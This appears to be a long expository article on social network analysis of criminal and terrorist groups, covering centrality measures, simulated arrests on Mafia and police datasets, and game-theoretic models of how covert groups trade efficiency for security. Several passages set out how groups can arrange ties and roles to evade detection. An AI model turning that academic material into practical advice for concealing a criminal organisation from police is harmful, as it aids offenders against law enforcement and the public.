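# Resilience of covert criminal networks to the arrest of hubs and brokers

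## Hubs, brokers and what it means to disrupt a network

Police and researchers often describe a drug ring, a mafia clan or a terrorist cell as a network, meaning a set of people and the relations between them. Each person is a node, and each recorded relation between two people, such as a phone call or a joint crime, is a tie. A few members, the hubs, usually have many more ties than the others. Brokers may know few people, but they connect parts of the network that would otherwise have little or no contact.

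These maps matter because police cannot arrest everyone. In *Lifting the lid on ‘disruption’* (2023), a Police Foundation paper, Skidmore noted that British law enforcement had counted 4,772 organised crime groups and, by 2020, knew of nearly 70,000 offenders, too many to prosecute. A team that can make only three arrests, or ten, has to choose its targets. It could arrest the boss, the member with the most contacts or the go-between, who are often different people. The right choice also depends on the network's resilience, its ability to withstand removals and recover its functions afterwards.

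### From case files to nodes and ties

Around 1990, the usual police tool was a hand-drawn link chart, with circles for people and lines for their associations. Analysts put the person with the most known associates in the middle. Sparrow (1991), in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence*, pointed out that such a chart only displays what the analyst has already worked out, and that choosing the central person this way favours whoever the police have watched most. He wanted agencies to use the mathematics of social network analysis to answer structural questions about their data, such as "which three individuals' removal or incapacitation would sever this drug-supply network?"

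In *Using social network analysis to study crime*, Bright, Brewer and Morselli (2021) credit Sparrow with opening the field to criminal justice records, but say that researchers took about a decade to follow him. They found 72 studies of this kind published by late 2018. Twenty drew on investigation files such as wiretap transcripts and surveillance reports, 17 on court files, 13 on databases of arrests and offenders, and 7 on prosecution files. The other 15 used intelligence reports, public inquiries or several kinds of record.

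To turn a police file into a network, a researcher first decides who belongs to it. Often that means everyone the investigation covered, so the network has the same gaps as the police's knowledge. The researcher then decides what counts as a tie. Any phone call between two suspects could count, or perhaps only calls about crime should. Two people arrested at the same place and time may not be accomplices. Bright and colleagues found that studies of "co-offending" variously defined it as shared arrests, shared accusations or actual participation in the same crime, which makes their results hard to compare.

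Whether investigators map phone calls or meetings can change who looks like a target, as a Sicilian case shows. Lebert (2025), in *Using Social Network Analysis to Combat Organized Crime*, used data from Operation Montagna, an investigation of Mafia clans that ran until 2007. Detention orders, wiretaps and surveillance reports yielded a network of phone calls, with 100 people and 124 ties, and a network of meetings, with 101 people and 256 ties. Only 47 people and 38 ties appear in both. One man, number 61 in the data, had 17 phone contacts but met just four people, so he looks like a prime target only in the phone network. Lebert reads him as a logistics coordinator who kept daily business moving and left strategic decisions to others.

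### Measuring position in a network of seven

Suppose that A, B and C all know one another, and so do E, F and G. D knows only C and E, and is the sole link between the two groups. This is a simple version of a cell structure. Sparrow described the Irish Republican Army similarly, as small, close-knit teams with orders travelling between them along seldom-used channels.

Analysts use degree centrality, the number of ties a node has, to find hubs. C and E have three ties each and everyone else, including D, has two, so C and E are the closest to hubs in this network.

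Betweenness centrality serves to find brokers. It measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

b(v) = Σ n(s, t | v) / n(s, t)

The sum runs over every pair of nodes s and t other than v. The lower term, n(s, t), is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and the upper term is the number of those paths that pass through v. If two routes between s and t are equally short and only one of them uses v, the pair contributes one half. In the network of seven there is just one shortest path for each pair, so the sum is a matter of counting pairs. Each of the three people on the left needs D to reach each of the three on the right, which makes 3 × 3 = 9. A and B both need C in order to reach D, E, F and G, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 for C, and by symmetry 8 for E. Nobody needs A for anything. (Some authors count each pair in both directions, as in the definition in *Betweenness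 Centrality*, an online guide to the measure. The scores then double to 18 and 16 and the ranking stays the same.)

The usual way to measure the effect of an arrest is to delete the arrested person's node and calculate the size of the largest connected component, the biggest group of nodes that can all still reach one another through ties.

| Node removed | Degree | Betweenness | Largest component left |
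|---|---|---|---|
| A (same for B, F, G) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C (same for E) | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Arresting D splits the network in half. Arresting C cuts off only A and B, and arresting A leaves the other six as connected as before. An analyst who chose targets by their number of contacts would have passed over D, whose arrest does the most damage.

Brokers are not always the best targets, because the best choice depends on how many people the police can arrest. If they arrest D, the best single target, one triangle will stay whole whomever they arrest next, so the largest component will still have three members. If they instead arrest C and E, the best pair, they leave A with B, F with G, and D alone, so no group has more than two members. Sparrow saw this difficulty and recommended that agencies look for small sets of people whose joint removal severs a network, preferably sets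 within their own jurisdiction.

Sparrow also argued that a good target is both central and hard to replace. A and B are substitutes in his sense because, apart from their tie to each other, they have the same contacts. If one is removed, the other can take over the work. C and E hold matching positions, each linking a triangle to the rest of the network. D has no counterpart. Sparrow applied the same idea to whole criminal trades. If few people can do a certain job, such as recruiting couriers, putting pressure on them may cause a shortage across many groups at once.

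In real networks, the hub and the broker can be the same person. One man in the Montagna phone network has both the most contacts and the highest betweenness, so the two measures pick the same target. *The Game is the Game* (Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, 2025) summarises the usual reading of the measures where they differ. Many direct contacts give a member access to collaborators but also expose him to the police, while a broker can move information and goods between others and keep his own contacts few. Neither measure reliably finds the boss. Catlin and colleagues note that the key players in such networks tend to be mid-ranking members who organise daily tasks. They also cite a human trafficking network whose "madams" were prominent but had few recorded ties. An analyst would have needed the transcripts and court files, as well as the network map, to see how much these women mattered.

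### Fragmentation, lost output and collapse

"Disruption" has no single authoritative definition, as Skidmore observes, and studies of it measure at least three different things. *Fragmentation* means that the map of the network breaks into pieces. *Lost output* is a fall in what the group does, such as the drugs it sells or the money it takes in. *Collapse* means that the group stops operating. A single arrest can cause any one of these without the others.

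Fragmentation is the easiest measure to calculate because it requires only a map of the network, which probably explains why so many studies rely on it. *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* (2020) simulated arrests using records of Sicilian Mafia meetings and phone calls, and found that removing fewer than 5% of the network's members cut its connectivity by 70%. The calculation doesn't show whether the clans would have extorted any less money.

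Even among measures of fragmentation, the choice can decide the result. *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* (2022) uses the number of separate components, the size of the largest one, and global efficiency. Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of one divided by the length of the shortest path between them, with pairs that have no path counted as zero. In the network of seven, removing either C or D leaves two components and a global efficiency of exactly 0.40 among the remaining six people. The two removals differ only in the size of the largest component, which is smaller when D is removed. An agency should therefore decide what it wants to achieve before it picks a metric. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point.

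How much output a network loses when a broker is arrested depends on what passes along the broker's ties. Suppose A, B and C import cocaine, E, F and G sell it, and D is the only link between them. Arresting D stops the business, at least for a while, although six of the seven people are still free. But if each triangle buys and sells on its own account and D only passes on gossip, the same arrest splits the network in the same way without reducing its output. Sparrow noted that in drug supply, goods flow one way and money the other, often through different people. Police can put the operation out of business by stopping either flow, so he advised analysts to map the two separately.

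Some recent work measures the different effects of disruption separately. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) uses an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow explicit rules and the group's behaviour results from their interaction. It simulates a drug trafficking organisation over five years and records whether the organisation survives, how many members it keeps and how much revenue it earns. An organisation can do well on one measure and badly on another; for instance, it may survive with far fewer members and much less revenue.

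The measures can even move in opposite directions. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes research with the Dutch National Police that combined intelligence data with computer modelling. The research found that criminal networks respond to crackdowns by becoming less visible, while their criminal activity holds steady or sometimes rises. Members of a covert group constantly trade efficiency against security, and a group that sheds ties to hide will look more fragmented on a police map. Assessing the crackdown by fragmentation alone would count the group's adaptation as a success for the police.

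Official practice tends to judge disruption by its effect on a group's output. Britain's National Crime Agency records a disruption when, for example, its work leaves a group "unable to operate at their usual level of criminality" (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026*, 2026). A group's ability to operate is closer to what the public cares about than the size of a network component, but it is much harder to observe. Skidmore points out that police typically judge success by a drop in the group's risk score, which they assigned themselves from their own intelligence.

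### Withstanding an arrest and recovering from it

All the figures for the network of seven describe the moment after an arrest, before anyone has reacted. If C and E know of each other, one phone call between them reconnects the network and brings the largest component back to six. If they don't, or if each suspects the other of having informed on D, the split may last.

Ayling (2009), in *Criminal organizations and resilience*, defines resilience as the capacity to absorb and withstand disruption, and to adapt when disruption forces a change. She borrows the idea from ecology, where researchers picture a system as a ball in a basin. A push may leave the ball in its basin or tip it into another, which represents a different stable state. For a gang, that state might be a new structure or a new line of business. A group that withstands arrests well has slack, such as spare members who can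 already do the work of those arrested. A group that recovers well can find new people, which Ayling says is easier with, among other things, a supportive neighbourhood and a steady supply of criminal contacts.

The distinction affects when a study should measure resilience. A count made the day after an arrest shows only how well the network withstood it. Manzi and Calderoni track resilience over months and years, because two groups that lose the same number of members may rebuild at very different speeds. Practitioners have long worried about such rebuilding. Sparrow quotes the crime analyst Peter Lupsha, who reported in 1980 that some of his colleagues wondered whether prosecuting individual mafia figures merely created openings for those below them to be promoted.

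### The group and the market

A group may also collapse permanently without much effect on the trade it worked in. If a town has five cocaine suppliers and police eliminate one, the other four can take over its customers. Skidmore treats the capacity of known crime groups and the amount of serious crime as separate targets, and warns that breaking up a drug supply network may not make drugs scarcer in the area.

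Bouchard (2007), in *On the Resilience of Illegal Drug Markets*, defines a drug market as resilient if buyers and sellers keep up their existing level of exchange despite outside pressure, so a market can be resilient even if particular groups in it do not survive. Bouchard argues that high prices and a decentralised structure help such markets to persist. High prices presumably draw in newcomers, and decentralisation means that no one seller's arrest removes much of the supply.

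The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, concluded in 2019 that a count of disruptions is a poor guide to whether the threat from serious and organised crime is shrinking. The National Crime Agency's figures support that conclusion. The agency recorded 7,580 disruptions in the year to March 2026, 6% more than the year before and the most it has ever counted, yet its annual assessment found that the overall threat had grown and would probably grow again. The disruptions did not necessarily fail, since the threat might have grown faster without them, and the count mixes arrests with seizures and prevention work.

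Pessimism about enforcement can go too far. *Naturalizing insecurity*, a critique of how people talk about the drug trade in the Americas, objects to portraying supply and demand as immune to enforcement, as if users will pay any price and a blocked smuggling route will simply move to the next country. Whether a given market withstands a given arrest has to be determined from prices, volumes and availability before and after it.

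The trade in small boats for Channel crossings shows why the answer may fall in between. In January 2026 a court sentenced a man to eleven years in prison after an investigation by the National Crime Agency and Belgian police. The agency believes he supplied equipment for half of all crossings in 2023, which would make him a very central supplier. Demand for crossings still stayed high, and over the year to March 2026 the agency and its European partners seized 533 boats or engines from the supply chain. The agency also sees signs that its seizures have raised the smugglers' costs and pushed them onto other supply routes.

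## Theory: why covert networks trade efficiency for security

When two smugglers phone each other to arrange a delivery, they get the work done faster, but they also leave a record that connects them. Researchers call this conflict the efficiency–security trade-off. Duxbury and Haynie (2019), in *Criminal network security*, define security as staying covert and evading the police, and efficiency as carrying out illegal business well enough to keep a place in the market. The trade-off matters directly for deciding whom to arrest, because a group that has chosen its ties with the police in mind may have no obvious hub, or may have given that role to someone the police will struggle to catch.

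### From secret societies to drug rings

The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in the early twentieth century that secret societies tend to be hierarchies. Bonnie Erickson (1981), in *Secret Societies and Social Structure*, compared groups as different as a prisoners' underground in Auschwitz and an American crime family, and concluded that they had no single form. Because members risked prison or death for belonging, they recruited people they already trusted, so the group's structure followed existing relationships. On this account, security limits whom a group can recruit, and the network can form without anyone designing it.

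Baker and Faulkner (1993), in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, examined whether security or efficiency shaped three price-fixing networks among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. They used testimony to reconstruct who had communicated with whom in the switchgear, transformer and turbine conspiracies. Experiments with small groups had shown that centralised networks handle simple tasks fastest. The switchgear and transformer networks were decentralised even though fixing those prices was fairly routine, and Baker and Faulkner inferred that the conspirators had put concealment ahead of efficiency. Turbines were more complicated products, and the conspirators who fixed their prices did form a centralised network, so the demands of the work still mattered. Managers who had dealt directly with more conspirators were more likely to be found guilty, presumably because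 more people could testify against them.

Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007), in *The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks*, argued that the balance depends on "time-to-task", or how long a group can wait before it has to act. Drug traffickers need regular income, so they have to keep buying, moving and selling, which requires them to keep talking. Terrorists may prepare a single attack for years and can stay silent for most of that time. Profit-seeking groups should therefore lean towards efficiency and terrorist groups towards security.

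As evidence, they compared two networks, the hijackers of 11 September 2001 and a drug-importing ring in Montreal. The analyst Valdis Krebs had mapped the hijackers from press reports and found that, although there were only 19 of them, a message between two of them would have needed 4.75 steps on average. Occasional meetings created shortcuts that reduced the average to 2.79. The Montreal ring had a busy core, surrounded by participants who put some distance between the core and the riskiest work. The contrast fits the theory, but it rests on one network of each kind, and the two maps came from different sources, newspapers for the hijackers and police wiretaps for the Montreal ring.

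### Do terrorists and traffickers really differ?

Later studies have not found a clear divide between criminal and terrorist networks. *Do terrorists make a difference in criminal networks* (Ünal, 2018) compared five ordinary drug networks in Turkey with five "narco-terror" networks affiliated with the PKK, the Kurdish militant organisation. On average, the narco-terror networks favoured security only slightly more, and when Ünal examined the networks one by one, no clear structural difference remained. Both kinds favoured efficiency, with many direct ties and a few powerful members coordinating the rest.

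This is stronger evidence against sorting groups by label than against time-to-task. The PKK-affiliated networks were selling drugs, so they faced a trafficker's deadlines whatever their politics, and Ünal concludes that the nature of the objective shapes the structure. Manzi and Calderoni, drawing on Ünal and on Diviák and colleagues (2022), find no consistent support for a categorical split between covert political, terrorist and criminal groups, since similar tensions appear in all three. Trafficking groups also differ from one another, and Manzi and Calderoni's simulation of secure and efficient traffickers starts from those differences.

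Terrorist cells can move towards efficiency as well. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) describes an analysis of the cells behind attacks at five places in South East Asia and in Madrid. All of them became denser as the attack approached, and they seem to have done little to rearrange their communications for secrecy. This counts against treating terrorist groups as a type that favours security. It fits time-to-task if what matters is the time left, because a cell with a week to go has as much to coordinate as a trafficker with a shipment due. The researchers suggested that police might let such a cell feel safe, wait for its ties to multiply, and then arrest all of its members instead of only its hubs, though police who do this risk waiting too long.

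Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Manzi and Calderoni point out that researchers often use density, centralisation and clustering to measure efficiency or security, although the same pattern can serve either purpose. Ünal, for example, interprets the many direct ties in the networks he studied as a sign of efficiency, but sees their dense subgroups of relatives and friends as protection against infiltration, because members who have known one another for years are harder to deceive.

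### Scoring a network for secrecy and information

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, avoided this ambiguity by defining both quantities in advance. They scored each possible network for secrecy and for information and multiplied the scores, so a very low score on either one brings the product near zero. This use of a product comes from bargaining theory. *Terrorist Network* (2013) explains it as the agreement two negotiators would reach if one were responsible for the group's secrecy and the other for its flow of information.

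The information score is

I = n(n − 1) / Σ l(i, j)

where n is the number of members and l(i, j) is the length of the shortest path from i to j. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair counts twice. The result is simply one divided by the average distance between members. It equals 1 when everyone knows everyone else, and for the hijackers, at 4.75 steps, it would be 0.21.

The secrecy score is

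S = Σ α(i) u(i)

where α(i) is the chance that member i is the one the police detect, and u(i) is the fraction of the network that stays hidden if they do. In the simplest version the police are equally likely to detect any member, and they then discover all of that member's contacts. With m ties in the network, the sum works out as S = (n² − n − 2m)/n², so every extra tie costs the same amount of secrecy wherever it is.

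In a five-person star, a hub knows the other four, who do not know one another. If the police detect the hub, nobody stays hidden. If they detect anyone else, they also find the hub, and three of the five stay hidden. Secrecy is therefore (0 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.48. Eight of the 20 ordered pairs are one step apart and 12 are two steps apart, so the total distance is 32 and the information score is 20/32, or about 0.63. The product of secrecy and information is 0.30. The table compares the star with a ring, in which each person knows two neighbours, and with the complete network, in which everyone knows everyone.

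| Network of five | Ties | Secrecy | Information | Score | Largest component after arresting a best-connected member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Complete | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The star scores highest, even though arresting its hub leaves the other four people with no contact, while the ring survives any single arrest as a chain of four. This is because the secrecy score counts how many people stay hidden after a detection, not whether they can still work together. It also assumes that the police strike at random, so they would hit the hub only one time in five. A group could be optimal by this score and still be very easy to break up with targeted arrests.

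The result also depends on how well the police can trace contacts. If they discover each of a detected member's ties with probability p, 2m in the secrecy formula becomes 2pm. At p = 0, when catching one person reveals nobody else, the complete network scores 0.80, the ring 0.53 and the star 0.50. At p = 0.5 all three score 0.40. Above that the star scores highest, consistent with the general result in *Terrorist Network* that no connected network scores higher than the star once p is at least one half. A group should therefore let all its members talk to each other directly if they can do so without leaving traces, but route everything through one person when it is under heavy surveillance.

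That second piece of advice stops working when central members are easier to detect. *R/secrecy.R*, the documentation of a software routine for these measures, says equal risk is a fair assumption early in an operation, but later a more central position makes discovery more likely. Lindelauf and colleagues model this as surveillance that moves at random from contact to contact, sometimes staying where it is. In the long run it spends more time on people with more ties, and the chance of detecting member i becomes (d(i) + 1)/(2m + n), where d(i) is that member's number of ties. In the star of five, the hub's risk rises from 20% to 38%, which lowers the star's secrecy to 0.37 and its total score to 0.23. The ring's score stays at 0.27 because all its members have the same number of ties, so the ring now leads.

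In larger networks, under the same assumption, the best structures are reinforced rings, which have some extra ties, and wheels, which are rings with a hub in the middle. If the group cares about its slowest message rather than its average one, the best structures resemble "windmill wing" graphs, in which small cells surround a central individual. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) reports that networks which balance secrecy and information in this way hold up well when the authorities capture their best-connected members. It finds support for the structural part of the argument in the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing and in a New York heroin network. The two versions of the model therefore have opposite implications for an arrest strategy, because a star is the easiest network to break by removing its hub and a reinforced ring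 is one of the hardest.

The risk of detection also limits the size of tight cells. Chuang and D'Orsogna cite a calculation for a cell in which everyone knows everyone and the police detect each tie with probability p. Such a cell will very probably be discovered if it has about 1/(2p²) members or more. That threshold is 50 people if p is 0.1 and 12 or 13 if p is 0.2, so doubling the detection probability cuts it to a quarter.

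### Trust, punishment and exposure

In the model of Lindelauf and colleagues, ties are useful because messages travel along them. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) starts instead from the fact that criminals cannot take a cheating partner to court, so they need some other hold over each other. In its model, members provide that hold by handing over damaging information about themselves, such as their identity, their whereabouts or incriminating evidence. If Ann gives hers to Bob, Bob can punish her for shirking, which makes her more reliable. But if the police catch Bob, they also catch Ann. The paper mentions a journalist who had to disclose his own address and those of his close family while reporting on organised crime.

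The model is a repeated game. In each round, every member chooses whether to cooperate. If n members cooperate, everyone receives λn, and each of those who cooperated pays a cost c. Because c is larger than λ, a member who thinks only about the current round does better by shirking, even though the group as a whole does best when everybody works. The threat of punishment can tip the decision the other way. The price is exposure. A member who has confided in nobody faces only her own probability of detection, α. Once she confides, her risk becomes

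1 − Π(1 − α(j))

where the product runs over the member herself and everyone who holds her information, directly or through a chain of confidants. A second confidant adds to this risk without making the possible punishment any harsher, so an efficient group never needs anyone to confide in more than one person.

A four-member example shows how police attention shapes a group's structure. The group gains 1 for each member who confides in someone and loses 2 for each arrest. The police catch A and B with probability ¼ each, and C and D with probability β each, where β is at least ¼. A and B should confide in each other. If C confides in D, the group's expected losses rise by 2β(1 − β), compared with ⅞(1 − β) if C confides in A or B. D is the better choice when β is below 7/16, and the group then consists of two separate pairs. Above that value, confiding in D is riskier, so C and D each confide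 in A or B, who become what Baccara and Bar-Isaac call the information hub.

The general result has the same form. If the police pay similar attention to everyone, the best structure is either separate pairs or no exchange of information. If attention is very uneven, the best structure is a hierarchy, with the one or two members the police are least likely to catch as the hub and those they are most likely to catch linked to it. Members with intermediate risk may stay outside the hierarchy in separate pairs.

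The outcome changes if the police follow crimes instead of people. Suppose the police have a ¼ chance of catching a member who takes part in the group's crimes and no chance of catching one who does not. Three members can then confide in a fourth who does nothing illegal, like the popular image of a boss who never touches the drugs, and the police never catch him. The three active members contribute 3 and their expected losses from arrest are 1.5, for a net value of 1.5. Two pairs in which all four members take part in crimes contribute 4, but each member is caught if either of the pair is, so the expected losses are 3.5 and the net value is only 0.5. The working paper gives the first arrangement, the hierarchy, a value of 3 because it leaves out the losses from the active members' own arrests, but the ranking is the same.

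Police strategy thus helps shape the organisations that the police face. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, if watching all members equally would lead a group to form pairs, the authorities can do better by leaving one member alone and dividing their effort equally among the rest. The others will then confide in that member, and the resulting hierarchy achieves less cooperation than the pairs would have, presumably because the person at the top has confided in nobody and so nobody can discipline him. The advice assumes that members know exactly how the police allocate their effort and reorganise in response, which is a lot to assume about real criminals. The weaker claim that structure responds to enforcement is easier to believe. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) extends this claim to legal limits on interrogation, since members can more safely confide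 in someone who would reveal less if detained.

The 2006 paper cites the Sicilian Mafia as evidence. Investigators there followed criminal activity and described a well-informed top level, the Cupola, whose members kept out of the crimes themselves. The paper contrasts this with modern terrorists, who seem to organise in cells and whose preparations are often legal, so the police have to watch individuals. These examples fit the model, but a handful of historical cases cannot show that enforcement caused the difference.

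### Who ends up as hub or broker

The theory predicts that if members design their network well, the person least likely to be caught will hold the position most valuable to the police. If police find members by investigating crimes, that person will commit few or none. He may also be hard to identify from phone records, because the ties in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model represent who holds whose secrets, and someone can hold everyone's secrets while rarely using the phone.

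A leader may also choose a network in which no position stands out. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) analyses a leader who designs the whole network and then picks her own place in it. Her best choice is either a ring or a core-periphery network, in which other members attach to a connected core. In a ring, everyone has two ties and the same betweenness centrality, so even a perfect map of the group would not show who leads it.

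The riskiest jobs should go to people with few other ties. In a variant of Lindelauf and colleagues' model, one pair of members has to make a more dangerous exchange than any other pair, and the optimal network gives that pair the fewest links to the rest. Someone who collects explosives or meets the foreign supplier could therefore look unimportant when members are ranked by number of contacts.

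Brokers face a similar problem because they have to move between groups without drawing attention. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a study of the Provisional IRA and of extremists on the social media site VKontakte, in which women had much higher betweenness centrality than men. This would follow from Baccara and Bar-Isaac's reasoning if the authorities suspected women less, but the centrality scores alone are not enough to establish the reason.

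If, however, members recruit people they already trust, as Erickson argues, the hub may just be whoever had the most trustworthy friends and relatives, and the broker whoever happened to belong to two families or neighbourhoods. Rearranging such ties is slow and difficult, so many groups will keep a structure that is not optimal under any model. Ünal's networks fit this description. Their key players were visible and central, and the groups depended on them so heavily that he thought losing them could bring down an entire network. PKK members often held these positions, so the organisation had not kept its own people out of view.

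Even a visible hub may have substitutes. *Zero-inflated stochastic block modeling of efficiency-security tradeoffs in weighted criminal networks* (2024) presents a statistical method that groups members with similar patterns of contact, and applies it to records of who attended a Mafia organisation's summits. Members of the same group are substitutes in Sparrow's sense, so arresting one leaves others who already have similar contacts.

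Time-to-task gives police reason to expect exposed hubs in groups that need money soon and have not yet felt much pressure. An arrest adds pressure, and researchers have observed networks shift towards security after losing a key member. If the survivors conclude that his phone gave him away, they have good reason to choose a successor who uses a phone less.

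## Simulated arrests on networks that do not react

In the simplest simulations of arrests, researchers delete people from a fixed map of a network and measure how much of the rest stays connected. These simulations leave out how the remaining members may react, such as by changing their phones, choosing a successor or lying low.

Researchers who simulate arrests borrowed the method from physics. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, deleted nodes from artificial networks and from a map of web pages and the links between them, sometimes at random and sometimes starting with the best connected. If all the nodes had similar numbers of ties, it hardly mattered which ones they deleted. If a few large hubs held many of the ties, the network survived even implausibly high random losses, but it quickly broke into disconnected pieces when they deleted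 the hubs first.

In these hub-heavy networks, which physicists call scale-free, the share of nodes with k ties is roughly proportional to k^−γ. If γ is 2.5, nodes with 10 ties are nearly six times as common as nodes with 20. A random deletion will almost always hit a node with few ties, so it does little damage. Police who arrested whomever they happened to catch would barely harm a criminal network with this structure, but they might break it up with a few arrests if they could identify its hubs.

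### One arrest at a time

Most simulated arrests follow the same steps:

1. Rank everyone on the map by a measure such as degree or betweenness centrality.
2. Delete the person at the top, along with all of that person's ties.
3. Count the members of the largest connected component and compare the number with its size at the start.
4. Recompute the ranking on what is left of the map, or simply move to the next name on the original list, and repeat.

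Researchers do this with several rankings, and usually with random arrests for comparison, to see which one shrinks the largest component fastest. A common summary of a whole run is

R = (1/N) Σ L(i)/N

where N is the number of people at the start and L(i) is the size of the largest component after i arrests. A lower R means more damage.

In the network of seven from the first section, ranking by betweenness removes D first, and the largest component shrinks from seven members to 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 over the successive arrests. These add up to 12, so R is 12/49, or 0.24. Ranking by degree removes C and then E, which gives 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so R is 11/49, or 0.22. Ranking by degree does more damage over the whole run, although ranking by betweenness does more with the first arrest. An agency that can make only a few arrests should care mostly about the start of the run. For this reason,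 in *Network disruption via continuous batch removal*, Jia, De Meo and colleagues (2024) stop scoring once a set share of the members, such as 20%, has been removed.

Recomputing the ranking after each arrest avoids some wasted arrests. Suppose two groups of traffickers communicate through a chain of two go-betweens. Both go-betweens start at the top of the betweenness ranking, but once police arrest the first, the second no longer connects the groups. Police following a fixed list would still arrest him next, while a recomputed list would place him at the bottom.

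### Why the top of the list is not the best set

Recomputing doesn't help if the two go-betweens work side by side, each with his own links to both groups. The network splits only if both are arrested, because messages can travel through either one. A method that judges one arrest at a time may never find this pair, since neither man looks valuable on his own.

Borgatti (2006), in *Identifying sets of key players in a social network*, showed that standard centrality measures are not optimal for choosing a set of people. The documentation of *keyplayer*, a software package for this kind of analysis, attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the most central individuals often have overlapping ties and together cover less of the network than their separate scores suggest. Borgatti also argued that the right set depends on its purpose, since the people best placed to spread something through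 a network may not be the ones whose removal would break it up.

Finding the best set of people to arrest is hard because the number of possible sets grows quickly with the size of the set. There are about 75 million ways to choose five people out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Finding the smallest set whose removal brings the largest component below a given size is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. Researchers either check every possible set on small networks or settle for a good approximation.

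Jia and colleagues merged the phone and meeting networks from Operation Montagna, the Sicilian Mafia investigation, into one connected network of 134 people and 320 ties. They then simulated police raids that each arrested between one and four people. For each raid, an exhaustive search tried every possible combination of people and chose the one that left the largest component as small as possible. A faster version considered only a shortlist of up to 15 people who ranked highly by degree or betweenness, or whose removal would split a component. The table shows the average share of the 134 people still in the largest component, measured after each raid until a fifth of the network had been removed.

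| Arrests per raid | Best conventional method | Exhaustive search | Search of a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The rows cannot be compared with one another because larger raids produce fewer measurements and skip the early ones, when the network is still mostly whole. Within each row, searching for sets beats the conventional methods as soon as police arrest more than one person at a time, as one would expect from Borgatti's argument. The advantage is small, averaging three to five fewer people in the largest component. With raids of four, the exhaustive search took about three and a half hours, while the shortlist took half a second. An agency that used a good ranking and kept recomputing it would not lose much on a network like this one, but the best conventional method changed with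 the size of the raid, and the agency would not know in advance which to use.

### Phone calls, meetings and shared crimes

An earlier experiment on the Montagna data, *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis*, analysed the phone and meeting networks separately. The researchers deleted people one by one, or in blocks of five to represent police raids, and recomputed the rankings as they went. They compared degree and betweenness with Katz centrality and collective influence, two measures that also count more distant contacts. Removing people by betweenness shrank the largest component fastest, and Katz centrality was the least effective. The drop of up to 70% mentioned in the first section came from removing the top 5% by betweenness, about five people in each network.

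Arresting people in blocks of five worked about as well as arresting them one at a time. This is unsurprising in a network that does not react, since the main advantage of a raid is that it gives the remaining members no time to react between arrests.

Some of the targets might be impossible to arrest, because a person can connect others in a phone network without having committed any crime. The networks include everyone who appeared in the records, even a baker or a fruit seller who had spoken to a member. Two of the ten people with the highest betweenness in the phone network were close to the Mafia but did not belong to it.

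Other Mafia data show how much the result depends on the kind of tie. Agreste, Catanese and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Resilience of Mafia Syndicates*, built two networks from ten years of investigations in northern Sicily. The first linked 1,716 people who had phoned each other. The second linked 104 people who had taken part in the same offence or whom police had seen together, 98 of whom were also in the phone network. The phone network had a few large hubs, with γ close to 2.5, and behaved as Albert and colleagues would expect. Removing fewer than 5% of its members in order of degree, or 15 to 20% in order of betweenness, destroyed the largest component.

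The crime network was far more resilient. Its members had about 50 ties each, so the average member was tied to nearly half of the others, and almost any two people were connected by many routes. Removing the top 5% at once reduced the largest component by 4.76%, roughly the share of people removed, so the arrests cut off nobody else.

Agreste and colleagues also report that arresting the top 5% one by one, with a new ranking each time, reduced the largest component by "up to 65%". This figure is inconsistent with the size of their network, which has 104 people and 2,596 ties. Removing five people leaves at least 2,091 ties among the other 99. If the largest component had shrunk by 65%, no connected group could have more than 36 members, and 99 people split into groups that small can have at most 1,611 ties. Perhaps the component fell *to* 65% of its original size, which would be consistent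 with the number of ties. Their recommendation to arrest people in sequence needs better support than this figure.

The crime network can also make the organisation look more connected than it is, because it links everyone who took part in the same offence. An offence involving ten people adds 45 ties, even if nine of them dealt only with the organiser. The phone network can make the organisation look less connected, because cautious members keep off the phone. The same organisation can therefore look fragile or almost impossible to break up, depending on what the researchers count as a tie.

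### Bridges between criminal communities

In *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence*, da Cunha and Gonçalves (2018) analysed a much larger network, taken from an anonymised extract of the police force's intelligence database as it stood in August 2013. Two people had a tie if an officer had reported that they were involved in the same federal investigation. The extract held 23,666 people, and the researchers ran their simulations on its largest connected component, which had 9,887 people and 19,744 ties. The crimes ranged from drug trafficking and bank robbery to election offences and the sexual abuse of children.

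The police network is strongly modular, meaning it consists of tight communities with few ties between them. Modularity compares the share of ties inside communities with the share expected by chance, and it cannot exceed 1. The network scored 0.96, but the score fell to 0.52 after the researchers shuffled its ties at random.

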